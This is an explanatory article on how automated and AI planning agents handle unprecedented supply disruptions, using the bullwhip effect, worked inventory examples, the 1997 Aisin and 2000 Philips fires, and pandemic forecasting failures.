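# AI planning agents in unprecedented supply disruptions

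## What planning agents do and what an unprecedented disruption is

A supply network is the suppliers, factories, distributors and shops that turn raw materials into goods on a shelf. Each buys from the one before it and has to decide how much to order, make or ship, usually before knowing how much customers want. People long made these decisions with formulas and spreadsheets. Software now makes some of them, and a growing share of that software uses machine learning, including the large language models behind chatbots.

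A planner, in the broad sense, is any system that decides orders, production or routes. Developers build and tune planners on ordinary conditions because nearly all the data comes from those conditions. A factory fire, a war or a pandemic can put a planner in a situation nobody prepared it for. It may have no useful action to take, or it may keep issuing orders that look normal but are wrong, which is harder to notice.

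### The planner's daily loop

A planner checks the stock, forecasts demand, places an order and waits for the delivery, often repeating these steps daily for every product in every warehouse. Most of the difficulty comes from the wait. Lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods, can last months, and the planner has to keep ordering in the meantime. Goods ordered but not yet received make up the supply line. A planner that ignored the supply line would order the same goods again every day until the first delivery arrived. Planners therefore usually base their orders on the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus the supply line, minus orders owed to customers. A shop with 4 units on the shelf, 16 on the way and nothing owed has an inventory position of 20.

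One of the simplest planners is the order-up-to policy (or base-stock policy), a rule that orders whatever brings the inventory position back to a fixed target. With a target of 20, a shop that sells 4 units orders 4. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) lists four conditions under which the rule is optimal: demand is steady, so past sales give no new information about future ones; the supplier can always deliver any quantity after a fixed lead time; placing an order has no fixed cost; and the purchase price does not change. Each order then equals the previous period's demand, so the supplier can see accurately how much customers buy.

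When any of these conditions fails, orders can swing more widely than sales. The bullwhip effect is the growth of those swings as they pass from the retailer up to the factory. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders for printers varied much more than customers' purchases did, and the orders that reached the company's chip division varied more still. Lee and colleagues traced the effect to four causes, one for each condition:

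- Buyers update their forecasts from recent sales, so a busy day leads to an order that replaces what customers bought and adds more for the demand the buyer now expects.
- Buyers who anticipate a shortage ask for more than they need, hoping for a larger share of what there is.
- Where each order carries a fixed cost, daily ordering is uneconomical, so buyers let demand build up and order in batches.
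- Where prices vary, buyers stock up when goods are cheap and hold off when they are not.

Forecast updating has an exact formula. Suppose demand in period t is D_t = d + ρD_(t−1) + u_t, where d is a constant, u_t is random noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how far one period's demand carries over into the next. The cheapest order is then

z = D₀ + k(D₀ − D₋₁), with k = ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1)) / (1 − ρ)

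where D₀ is the latest period's demand, D₋₁ the demand before that, and L the lead time. The term D₀ replaces what customers just bought, and the rest adjusts for the new forecast. Take ρ = 0.5 and a lead time of four days. Then k is about 0.97, and a jump of 10 units in daily sales adds almost 20 units to the order. Over time the variance of orders comes to about 2.9 times the variance of sales. With no lead time at all it would still be 1.75 times. (The derivation assumes that buyers can return surplus stock free of charge, which Lee and colleagues admit is not a traditional assumption.)

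John Sterman had earlier attributed the bullwhip effect to human error, after experiments with a supply chain game in which players tended to disregard goods already on order. Lee and colleagues accept that error is part of the cause, but in their model the swings appear even when buyers are fully rational, so better arithmetic alone will not solve the problem. Defensive over-ordering matters little while goods are plentiful, but it can badly distort the order data once a disruption makes them scarce.

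### Three kinds of planner

The order-up-to policy is a fixed rule. A person picks the target, and anyone can work out in advance what the rule will order in any situation.

A trained neural network replaces the formula with a large mathematical function that takes figures such as stock, supply line and recent sales and outputs an order quantity. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers until its orders perform well on past or simulated demand. The Chinese retailer Alibaba has deployed a planner of this kind. A network can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but this also means that nobody chose how it responds to inputs far from its training data.

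A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads numbers and text describing the state of a business and issues decisions. Such agents are attractive in a disruption mainly because they can read text, which is how bad news tends to arrive. In *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach*, AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup (2026) built a system of seven such agents that reads the news, works out which of a manufacturer's direct and indirect suppliers an event affects, and recommends alternatives. AlMahri and colleagues argue that older software agents follow if-then rules and cannot handle types of disruption the rules do not cover. On 30 invented scenarios involving three carmakers, the new system scored between 0.962 and 0.991 on its core tasks (1 is perfect), took under four minutes per event, and cost about eight cents per event.

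Those are good scores, but AlMahri and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves, around five classes of disruption, so the test gives little evidence of how the agents would handle a sixth. They warn that language models may rely on patterns in their training data that do not carry over to novel disruptions, and may state falsehoods with apparent confidence. Their design leaves the critical calculations to conventional code and lets managers approve, revise or override each recommendation before anyone carries it out.

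Some systems combine a language model with conventional optimization software. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Microsoft uses to supply its data centers. A human planner asks a question in plain English, such as how costs would change if a warehouse closed for a week. The language model translates the question into a small change to a mathematical model, the optimization software solves it, and the person decides what to do. The paper found that language models could not yet build a reliable mathematical model of a complex industrial network from scratch. The Microsoft system ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so that finding is a poor guide to 2026 models. The paper also reported a lack of proper tools for checking whether a complete mathematical model written by a language model was right,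 and a more capable language model does not by itself provide those tools.

### How far firms let planners act alone

Most AI planning products were not fully autonomous as of May 2026. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, described full autonomy as software that generates plans, picks the best one and carries it out with no human intervention. It accused some vendors of "agent washing", or relabeling conventional automation as agentic AI. It recommended agents for high-volume planning work where errors have minor consequences, such as forecasting demand for products with stable sales.

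HFS Research's *The supply chain AI debate is over* (2026) found that 83% of surveyed organizations were investing in supply chain AI and 13% had finished deploying it in at least one area. HFS then asked more than 30 senior leaders, at meetings in New York and London, whether any operation in their own firm ran from detecting a problem to acting on it with no person involved. Almost none could name one. The exceptions were narrow, such as choosing a carrier or matching invoices to orders. One leader who had claimed to run an autonomous function conceded that the machine only flags problems and people still decide.

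Other surveys have similar findings. RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents trust AI to make critical decisions without human review, while 54% prefer that AI suggests and people decide. The survey covered 514 leaders in January 2026, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions*. RELEX also describes this 10% as comfortable with AI making "some decisions solo", which is a weaker claim, so the figure is better read as a rough measure of attitude than as a count of working systems. *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 180 planning leaders, concludes that fully autonomous planning "remains an aspiration". Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that only 17% of their organizations were pursuing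 an immediate, transformational redesign of how they work.

All of these publishers have a commercial interest in the subject. RELEX sells planning software, Boston Consulting Group sells advice, and HFS wrote its paper with Genpact, which sells supply chain services. A seller of AI has reason to exaggerate how much of it is already in use, which makes the low numbers more believable. It also has reason to describe a gap that its own services can fill, and the HFS paper recommends a redesign of the kind Genpact could supply. Still, several separate surveys agree on the basic picture. They measure what firms allow the software to do, so they don't show what it could do if firms allowed more.

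Claims about what planning agents will do in the future deserve caution. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) describe agents that detect a disruption, choose a response and execute it within minutes, inside guardrails (fixed limits on what a planner may do, such as a spending cap). Metzger is an executive at SAP, a large vendor of business software, and the article offers no measured results. He and Gieger acknowledge that most supply chains still depend on people passing decisions between disconnected systems. They also warn that a badly governed agent makes wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that many firms with similar data and software could all rush to the same suppliers at once. Gartner (2026) has predicted that 60% of disruptions will be resolved without human intervention by 2031, but it is also quoted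 in MHL News' *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Without Humans* as saying that, for now, firms should fully automate only low-risk decisions.

### What makes a disruption unprecedented

A situation is out of distribution for a planner when it is unlike the data or simulations that developers used to train, tune or test that planner. The same port strike may be new to a neural network trained on three calm years of data but familiar to one trained on twenty years. It is often hard to tell whether a situation is out of distribution for a language model, because its training text probably includes accounts of many past strikes, fires and wars, and it is hard to predict how much of that the model will apply to a given case.

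Three different situations tend to go under the name "unprecedented", and they make different demands on a planner.

An event can be rare but of a known kind. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a winter storm that closes a factory for seven days. The planner's model already includes the factory, so someone sets its output to zero for a week and reruns the calculation.

An event can also be of a known kind but unprecedented in size, as when demand triples in a week after never having risen by more than a third. A fixed rule will apply the same formula as always, which may or may not work well. A neural network has to extrapolate, and its training doesn't ensure that its output will be sensible. This kind of disruption is at least visible in the inputs, since a simple comparison with past data would show that demand is far outside its usual range.

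The workings of the network can also change. A supplier that used to fill every order may start rationing, or a route may close so that goods already on the water never arrive. The argument for the order-up-to rule in Lee and colleagues' model then no longer holds, because it assumes that the supplier delivers any quantity after a fixed lead time. This kind of change is hard to detect because every input may stay within its normal range. The same stock figure and supply line now lead to a different result, but a planner that checks only whether today's numbers resemble yesterday's will find nothing wrong.

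### A failure that no check catches

For example, a shop faces demand of 4 units a day. Deliveries arrive in the morning, customers come during the day, and each evening an order-up-to rule brings the inventory position back to 20 units. Lead time is four days, so an order placed on Monday evening arrives on Friday morning. Customers who find the shelf empty buy elsewhere. Normally, each evening ends with 4 units on the shelf and 16 in transit.

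One evening, 12 of the units in transit are lost, perhaps in a truck fire. Nobody corrects the books, which still list 20 units. Only 8 remain, 4 on the shelf and 4 that will arrive in four days.

| Day after the loss | Units arriving | Units sold | Sales lost | Units ordered | Recorded position | Real position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
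| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 8 |

The pattern repeats forever. The rule replaces only what the shop sells, and each replacement takes four days, so 8 real units can support sales of at most 8/4 = 2 a day. Half the customers leave without buying, but the recorded position is on target every evening, every order is an ordinary size, and orders match sales. If the shop keeps no record of those lost sales, the figures look like a drop in demand. This is a silent failure, in which the planner keeps issuing wrong decisions that look normal, with no error or warning. A manager checking each order against the same records would have no reason to refuse one.

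A planner that learns from its sales does worse. If the target is five times the average daily sales of the past four days, it is 20 in normal running. Three days after the loss, the average has fallen to 2 and the target to 10. The records still include 12 units that do not exist, so the recorded position can never drop below 12, which is above the target, and the planner never orders again. The shop sells its last unit on day five.

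Checking a list of orders that are still open after their lead time has passed would expose the problem, and many firms keep such a list. It shows that goods are overdue but not whether they are late or lost, and these call for opposite responses. Reordering goods that are only late leaves the shop with too much stock.

Garro and colleagues describe a similar case at a real medical technology firm, whose planning software used lead times, capacity limits and stock calculations that did not match its actual operations. Even when given accurate demand figures, the software overstated how much the firm needed to make. Here the error led to too much stock rather than too little, and it did not go entirely unnoticed, since planners distrusted the output and overrode it by hand. Within months of correcting the parameters, checking the forecasts and tightening its planning process, the firm had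 cut the demand figure driving its plans by about $100 million, with no loss of service.

### When a decision needs improvisation

Most decisions people make in response to a disruption are routine and only require recalculating with new numbers. A decision needed improvisation, and was beyond what a planner could have done, if it required an action outside the planner's options, information outside its inputs, or a changed goal or rule.

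In the shop example, raising the target from 20 to 32 would restore full sales, because 32 on the books would then mean 20 in reality. Changing the target is recalculation, but finding out that it needs to rise by 12 is not, because somebody has to call the carrier and learn that the truck burned. Buying stock from a rival would be an action outside the rule's options, and holding back the last units for a hospital would change the goal. Planning agents can lack information in ordinary weeks too. HFS Research describes a pet care and confectionery business whose AI flags, 15 days ahead, an order that the firm will be unable to fill. The AI cannot change the production plan, because the plan reflects promises to partners that only the human planners know about.

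The result of the test depends on the type of planner. Contacting the carrier goes beyond what a planning formula does, but it may be routine for a language-model agent with access to email.

Mendonça and Wallace (2007), in *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management*, start from the fact that responders must develop new procedures and use them almost at the same time. Mendonça, Hu and Gu (2007), in *Cognitive-level Support for Improvisation in Emergency Response*, divide improvisation into two stages. Responders first recognize that no planned procedure applies, or that they cannot carry out the one that does. Then they put together a new one, for instance by moving the injured in a school bus or using fire trucks as showers after a chemical accident. An order-up-to rule has no equivalent of the recognition stage, because it returns an order for any input.

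In *Improvisation as a Mindset for Organizational Analysis* (1998), the organizational theorist Karl Weick used the term more strictly. He borrowed a scale from jazz that runs from small liberties with a melody to new music with little or no resemblance to it, and advised being "stingy" with the word improvisation. On that scale, a school bus used as an ambulance might count only as a variation. The test used here requires less originality but is also meant to exclude minor adjustments. By contrast, *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* cites Kathleen Tierney's argument that an event requiring no improvisation is probably not a disaster. That may be true of whole events, but it does not follow that every decision within them needs improvisation.

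People also do not reliably improvise when they need to. Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) examines the Mann Gulch fire in Montana, where a crew of 16 firefighters was caught in the path of the flames. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, burned a patch of grass and lay down in the ashes. He ordered the others to join him, but all 15 ran, and only two of them survived. Weick argues that people under pressure fall back on their most practiced responses. Escalation, the transfer of a decision from a planning agent to a person, therefore does not guarantee a better decision.

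Recalculation can also go wrong. A tripling of demand requires no new action, information or goal, but a neural network that was never trained on demand that high may order far too much or far too little.

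## Two supplier fires: Aisin in 1997 and Philips in 2000

Two factory fires, one in Japan in 1997 and one in New Mexico in 2000, each cut off the supply of a small part that large companies could not do without. People made all the decisions in both cases, without an AI planner, and the accounts are detailed enough for us to ask which of those decisions software could have made.

### The fire at Aisin

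Early on Saturday, February 1, 1997, a fire in Kariya, Japan, destroyed the machines that the parts maker Aisin Seiki used to make brake proportioning valves, or P-valves. A P-valve controls the pressure on a car's rear brakes to help prevent skidding. It was about the size of a pack of cigarettes and cost 770 to 1,400 yen, but nearly every Toyota needed one, and Aisin made 32,500 a day in that one plant. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) describes Aisin as Toyota's sole source. *The Benefits and Constraints of Temporary Sourcing Diversification in Supply Chain Disruption* (Whitney, Luo and Heller, 2014) puts Aisin's share of Toyota's P-valve purchases in Japan at about 90%. A Wall Street Journal report, *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant* (Reitman, 1997), puts it at 99%.

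Nishiguchi and Beaudet report that Toyota and Aisin had only two or three days' worth of valves. Reitman reports that most Toyota plants had a four-hour supply. Both could be true if Aisin held most of the stock. By Wednesday nearly every Toyota assembly line in Japan had stopped. The first plants reopened on Thursday, and by the following Monday all the plants were running at close to normal volume.

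Estimates of Toyota's lost production range from two days to four and a half. The lower figure counts only the days when practically everything was shut. The higher one, from Whitney and colleagues, fits the shortfall of about 70,000 cars, given that Toyota had planned to build 15,500 a day. Toyota said it later made up most of the shortfall with overtime and extra shifts.

Replacing Aisin's machines would take months. But the fire had spared the supply of raw castings, the other components and the assembly area, so Aisin mainly needed other firms to do the machining, which meant drilling precise holes in metal blocks. It set up an emergency unit at 5:30 that morning, while the building was still burning, and began faxing design drawings to other firms the next day. Nishiguchi and Beaudet count 62 firms that began making valves, most of which had never made a P-valve, and about 150 more that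 helped indirectly, including 70 makers of machine tools.

The helpers also lacked the right equipment. Aisin had used special-purpose machines built to make this one part in high volumes. The helpers had machining centers, general-purpose machines that can cut many kinds of part but more slowly. Aisin's drawings left out details that a newcomer needed, and its engineers could not supply them because their knowledge applied mainly to Aisin's own machines. Aisin had salvaged only enough drills to give each firm one, and these fitted machining centers poorly.

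Each firm therefore worked out its own method. Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, finished the first prototype on Monday. Denso, the largest supplier in Toyota's group, sent some of its other work elsewhere to free about 40 machining centers, then rewrote Aisin's drawings and instructions to suit them. Aisin passed the new versions on, but another supplier, Taiho Kogyo, rejected five of six design changes because they were incompatible with its equipment. Kayaba gave the job to three small prototype makers, one of which had six employees and made its own drills. Brother, which makes sewing machines, spent about 500 hours of labor converting a milling machine that then produced 40 valves a day, according to Reitman.

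The accounts differ on who was in charge. Nishiguchi and Beaudet describe a self-organized effort with very little direct control by Toyota, and Whitney and colleagues name Aisin as the coordinator. Reitman reports that Toyota executives divided up the valve-making assignments in a "war room" at Aisin's headquarters and that Toyota sent more than 400 engineers. "Self-organized" seems a fair description of how firms solved their technical problems, but less so of how they got their assignments.

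Nobody agreed on a price in advance. Toyota employees ordered machinery and materials without proper invoices and changed shifts without the required notice. Aisin later reimbursed the helpers' direct costs, including labor. Toyota also paid each of its direct suppliers 1% of that supplier's sales to Toyota from January to March, more than 15 billion yen in all. The helpers had selfish motives too. Nishiguchi and Beaudet point out that a firm that refused could have lost future business with Toyota, and that most suppliers were losing millions of yen for every day the plants stood idle. Many firms still declined because they judged their equipment or skills inadequate.

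Sources differ on how much the outside firms contributed. Nishiguchi and Beaudet report that Aisin was making less than 10% of the valves when Toyota returned to full planned output, about two weeks after the fire. Whitney and colleagues write that the temporary suppliers never provided more than about 30% of what Aisin needed, and that makeshift lines inside Aisin and its group companies machined most of the rest. Part of the gap may come from how each paper classifies those group companies. Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed people within two months of the fire, while Whitney and colleagues visited Aisin more than a decade later but had both companies in their study check the draft. If the later figure is right, the volunteer firms mattered most in the first days, when even a few thousand valves allowed some plants to reopen.

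### The fire at Philips

On the evening of March 17, 2000, lightning struck a power line in New Mexico, and a fire broke out at a chip plant in Albuquerque owned by Philips, the Dutch electronics company. Staff put it out within ten minutes. The flames ruined eight trays of silicon wafers, enough to make chips for several thousand phones. But chip making requires almost dust-free rooms, and smoke and water also contaminated millions of chips in storage. *The Spider's Strategy* (Mukherjee, 2008) reports that two rival phone makers, Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden, took 40% of the plant's shipments. Philips decided to fill their orders first once the plant was running again.

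On March 20 Philips called its customers and said the disruption would last about a week. A Nokia employee who tracked chip deliveries had already noticed and reported that a routine message from Philips was missing. Tapio Markki, Nokia's top component purchasing manager, took Philips's call. He had once worked for a semiconductor company and knew that the cleanup would take longer than a week. He told his superiors, and Nokia began checking the status of five parts every day instead of once a week. This was standard procedure for several components a year, almost all of them from plants that turned out to be working normally.

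The daily contact did not reassure Nokia, and its executives pressed Philips to do more. On March 31 Philips admitted it needed more time. One Nokia team, with help from the company's chief executive, worked with Philips on alternative production plans. A second redesigned some of the chips so other plants could make them, and a third looked for other manufacturers. Two existing suppliers responded within five days. Philips had no spare capacity that year, so helping Nokia meant rearranging production as far away as Eindhoven and Shanghai.

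Ericsson received the same estimate and did little at first. Sheffi (2006) explains in *Building A Resilient Organization* that the company had enough safety stock to cover a one-week delay. Waiting would have been sensible if the estimate had been right.

Accounts of what went wrong inside Ericsson conflict. According to Mukherjee, Ericsson's executives got the call and believed what Philips told them, and the head of the phone division became involved only in early April. In a business school teaching case, Walker and Wilson write that a low-level technician received the news and did not tell his supervisors until early April. A rule requiring employees to report bad news to their supervisors would have helped in Walker and Wilson's account, but not in Mukherjee's, where the executives already had the news and thought it harmless.

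According to Sheffi, Nokia had secured the world's supply of the chips by the time Ericsson understood the problem. Ericsson expanded its own production of the chipsets in Sweden but still fell an estimated 7 million phones short, according to its company history, *The problem with mobile phones*. Walker and Wilson write that Nokia lost no production. Sources disagree on how long the shutdown lasted. Grey and Shi, in *Enterprise Risk Management*, write that it was "only a few weeks", while Mukherjee's book gives six weeks and Ericsson's history gives months. Some of these figures may refer to the restart and others to the return to full output.

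Figures for Ericsson's losses vary even more, because they measure different things:

- In the second quarter of 2000 the phone division lost 2.29 billion kronor (about $255 million). CNNMoney (2000) reported that Ericsson blamed a worsening mix of products as well as the fire.
- In July, Ericsson warned that the fire and component shortages would reduce its annual earnings by $333 million to $445 million, according to Mukherjee. The loss of $400 million cited by Supply & Demand Chain Executive falls in that range.
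- For the whole year, Sheffi gives a loss of 16.2 billion kronor for the division, and Ericsson's history gives 24 billion, half of it restructuring costs. The difference is close to the 8 billion kronor of additional restructuring charges in Ericsson's annual results.

Sheffi converts the smaller annual loss to $2.34 billion, and the $400 million is about a sixth of that. The July forecast may have been too low, but the fire was clearly not Ericsson's only problem. Buyers were switching to cheaper phones, and in October Ericsson's board asked for better battery life and a faster focus on design. Some accounts say a ten-minute fire drove Ericsson to stop making phones independently and enter a joint venture with Sony in 2001, but they omit these other problems.

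### Which decisions needed improvisation

The table applies the improvisation test to the main decisions. It assumes an optimizer (software that searches for the best plan) with access to the firm's records and any information the firm had received from its suppliers.

| Decision | What an optimizer could have computed | What it could not have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers choose which lines to stop first | How long each type of valve would last, and which models to build in the meantime | Toyota's decision not to demand priority over Aisin's other customers, which was a choice of goal |
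| Aisin looks for substitute producers | A list of firms that already made similar valves | Which other firms had suitable machines and would help; this took phone calls and meetings |
| Helpers make valves without Aisin's machines | A production schedule, once somebody knew how long each valve took | New drills, machine programs and instructions |
| Helpers start work with no agreed price | The cost of each day of shutdown | Permission to suspend the usual rules on contracts, invoices and shifts |
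| Nokia checks five parts daily | The trigger: an expected message had not arrived | Nothing, because the procedure already existed |
| Nokia and Ericsson judge the one-week estimate | Whether stock would last a week | Whether the estimate was true |
| Nokia gets chips from other Philips plants | A plan, given figures for Philips's capacity | Those figures, and Philips's consent to rearrange its factories |
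| Nokia redesigns chips | Nothing, because the design is a fixed input | A design that other plants could make |
| Ericsson expands chipset production in Sweden | How many more phones the extra chipsets would allow | The new production capacity itself |

Isuzu and Suzuki also bought valves from Aisin but escaped the disruption, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*. They had three to five days of stock and shifted production toward models that did not use Aisin's valves. Calculation was enough to produce this plan, and an optimizer could have found it in seconds.

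The one-week estimate is the most worrying row for anyone who wants to automate these decisions. Given a one-week delay and enough stock to cover it, an optimizer would correctly have produced a plan in which Ericsson did nothing. If the plant was actually out of action for six weeks, Ericsson had no cover for five of them. Its records would have shown no problem until the stock ran down, and by then Nokia had bought the alternatives. A language-model agent might well have had the information that a contaminated chip plant rarely recovers in a week, but this would have helped only if the agent had checked the supplier's figure against it before using the figure in the plan.

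Some work that once took improvisation has since become routine. In 2008 Ericsson built Sites@Risk, a tool that takes the location of an incident and within minutes maps every nearby plant and office belonging to Ericsson, its suppliers or their suppliers. Norrman and Wieland happened to arrive at Ericsson's headquarters on the morning of an earthquake in Osaka in 2018. They report in *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (2020) that staff had already identified the suppliers in the area and estimated how much revenue was at stake. Local purchasing offices had also contacted these suppliers and learned that the earthquake had not affected them, which the map alone could not show.

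### What the recoveries depended on

The Aisin recovery is usually taken to show that long, close relationships between firms make a supply network resilient. Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that years of shared training, staff exchanges and joint problem-solving gave Toyota's suppliers the skills to cooperate, and that the incentive to please Toyota would not have been enough without those skills. Their evidence is a single successful recovery, so it cannot separate the effect of the relationships from the effect of the part the suppliers had to make.

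Whitney and colleagues compare the Aisin fire with the July 2007 earthquake that stopped production at Riken, which made about half of Japan's piston rings. Like Aisin, Riken had close, long-standing ties to Toyota, but no substitute producers came forward. Manufacturers develop a piston ring together with a particular engine over about three years, so even another piston ring maker could not have copied one on short notice. Instead, carmakers and equipment manufacturers sent about 650 people to help repair Riken's machines, and production resumed within a week. Toyota still lost production of more than 120,000 cars, well above its loss after the Aisin fire.

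Relationships brought help in both cases, but the kind of help possible depended on the part. Almost any competent machine shop could learn to machine a P-valve within days. Whitney and colleagues argue that most car parts are more like piston rings, which other shops could not learn to make so quickly, and that the Aisin recovery is therefore a poor model for the typical disruption. A planner that had learned from Aisin to look for substitute producers would have wasted days at Riken.

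Close ties may not even be necessary for emergency help. After a fire in 2005 at Rotoflex, a Swiss maker of dyes for food packaging, three other companies started production for it with no legal or financial agreement in place, though they later bargained hard. This one brief example suggests that trust may affect the price of emergency help more than whether it arrives.

The contrast between Nokia and Ericsson is even weaker evidence. It involves only two firms, and they differed in more than their response to the fire. Nokia happened to have a purchasing manager who knew chip factories, and Ericsson's phone business was already struggling. Their results also depended on each other, because chips were scarce and Nokia succeeded partly by securing supply that Ericsson then could not get. If both firms had reacted on the first day, they would have competed for the same capacity, and at least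 one would probably still have run short.

Hindsight also affects accounts of Nokia's response. *The Collapse of Nokia's Mobile Phone Business* (Peltonen, 2019) describes how commentators treated Nokia's management as exemplary while the company was succeeding and as a textbook failure once it was not. Mukherjee's book dates from the successful years and relies on what Nokia's managers remembered six years after the fire. But Mukherjee rejects the popular story of a brilliant crisis manager. Pertti Korhonen, who ran Nokia's phone operations and supply chain at the time, told Mukherjee that inside the company the fire had been "business as usual."

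That remark suggests Nokia's advantage began with a routine, the daily check, and improvisation came later. Routines need upkeep, though. Ericsson built an extensive system for managing supply risk after the fire, but Norrman and Wieland found that the culture behind it faded between 2002 and 2007. Key people had retired, and staff had few incidents to practice on.

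## Replenishment systems in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic

The fires at Aisin and Philips each cut off the supply of a single part, and people worked out the response by hand. By March 2020, most retailers had software that forecast sales and recommended orders, and some let it order automatically. Within days, the pandemic changed what customers bought, and it affected many products at once, so it tested automated planning under conditions very different from those in its data.

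### How fast buying changed

Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego used to be among the most common searches on Amazon. In the week of April 12, 2020, toilet paper, face masks, disinfectant and similar goods made up the entire top ten, as Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. In several countries, such products had filled the list in less than a week at the end of February. Heaven found that the change caused problems for software for managing inventory, detecting fraud and targeting marketing, because its developers had trained it on normal behavior.

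Instacart, an American company that sends shoppers to collect groceries from stores for its customers, used a machine-learning model to predict whether a particular store would have a particular item. The model ordered no stock, so it was not a planner, but it learned from recent records, like a sales forecast. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the metric Instacart used to evaluate the model fell from 93% to 61% from mid-March. The training data came from weeks when customers bought toilet paper only occasionally. In *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, Instacart later wrote that the share of orders canceled because items were out of stock had jumped.

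Instacart could see almost immediately that its predictions of item availability were failing, because its shoppers mark every item as found or not found. A retailer forecasting demand can't check its forecasts this way when a shelf is empty, because nobody records what customers would have bought.

On March 31, 2020, SAP's *Forecast configuration guidelines to cope with hoarding and out of stocks* warned retailers that "manual intervention is now needed to stabilize the supply chain" and that each category and location needed a different approach. SAP sells replenishment software, so it had little reason to exaggerate the software's limits.

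### A forecast that lags, then overshoots

Exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method, shows why the errors lasted. Each week it moves the forecast part of the way toward the latest demand:

F_(t+1) = F_t + α(D_t − F_t)

Here F_t is the forecast for week t, D_t is the demand in that week, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A low weight keeps the forecast steady when sales vary at random, but also makes it slow to follow a real change.

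Suppose a shop uses a weight of 0.2. Demand has been 100 units a week, jumps to 300 for four weeks, and then returns to 100. At the end of each week the shop orders enough to bring its inventory position to three times the new forecast. Suppose also, for simplicity, that customers who find the shelf empty wait for their goods.

| Week | Demand | Forecast | Forecast minus demand | Units ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
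| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | −200 | 420 |
| 2 | 300 | 140 | −160 | 396 |
| 3 | 300 | 172 | −128 | 377 |
| 4 | 300 | 198 | −102 | 361 |
| 5 | 100 | 218 | +118 | 29 |
| 6 | 100 | 194 | +94 | 43 |
| 7 | 100 | 176 | +76 | 55 |
| 8 | 100 | 160 | +60 | 64 |

The forecast closes a fifth of the gap between itself and demand each week. If demand had stayed at 300, the forecast would have been more than 10% too low for nine weeks. Instead, demand falls in week 5, the same week the forecast peaks. The forecast then stays more than 10% too high for twelve weeks, so a four-week surge leaves it off by more than 10% for sixteen weeks in total.

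Orders swing more than demand, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. By the end of week 4, the shop has ordered 354 more units than customers have demanded, and in week 5 its order drops from 361 units to 29. A supplier that sees only the orders might expand production just before orders collapse.

A routine check might miss the problem afterwards. Once the forecast is back at 100, its earlier shortfalls and later excesses total about 590 units each and cancel exactly, so the average error over the whole period is zero even though the forecast was badly wrong for months.

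The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work during pandemics* reports a case from spring 2020 in which a manufacturer's sales at a major retailer rose by 40% in March, and the retailer placed a huge order for April. The manufacturer knew that demand had already fallen back and told the retailer to buy less. Joel Beal, whose analytics company Alloy worked with the manufacturer, said he was seeing this "over and over" because many systems had not caught up. Beal named neither company, so readers cannot check how much of the order came from software and how much from a buyer's judgment.

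Suppliers often had less warning. Saarinen, Loikkanen and colleagues (2020) interviewed grocery companies in Finland during the first wave. A fresh food producer whose customers had been ordering 10 to 12 pallets suddenly received orders for 20. One small supplier first learned of the change in demand when its orders doubled.

### Empty shelves hide demand

The example above assumes that the shop can see demand, but some shops record only their sales, like the one that lost goods in a truck fire. If customers want 300 units a week and such a shop receives 150, a forecast with a weight of 0.2 goes from 100 to 110, 118 and 124. It can't rise above 150 during the shortage because it is tracking sales, which are limited by supply.

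A retailer can try to estimate the sales it missed after a product ran out. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba extrapolates from the time of day when the stock ran out. If 150 units sell out halfway through the day, the estimate for the whole day might be 300. This is reasonable when customers arrive evenly, but it can greatly overestimate demand when they line up before opening to buy the day's toilet paper, because most of the demand then comes in the first hour.

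Shortages also distort the records of products that remain in stock. Saarinen and colleagues found that Finnish customers were much more willing than usual to accept similar substitutes, so retailers could concentrate on keeping some kind of pasta on the shelf instead of every brand. But a forecasting model trained on sales from those weeks would count these purchases as ordinary demand for the substitutes. Saarinen and colleagues call the sales data from the acute phase "censored and unreliable" and report that expert knowledge, passed on in daily calls, became more important than shared data.

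### The peak stays in the data

A surge in sales eventually fades from a smoothed forecast, but it reappears in a forecast based on the same season in earlier years. Suppose a planner predicts sales for a week in March by averaging sales in that week over the past three years. If sales were 100 in 2018, 100 in 2019 and 300 in 2020, it forecasts 167 for 2021. If demand then returns to 100 and stays there, the planner repeats the error in 2022 and 2023.

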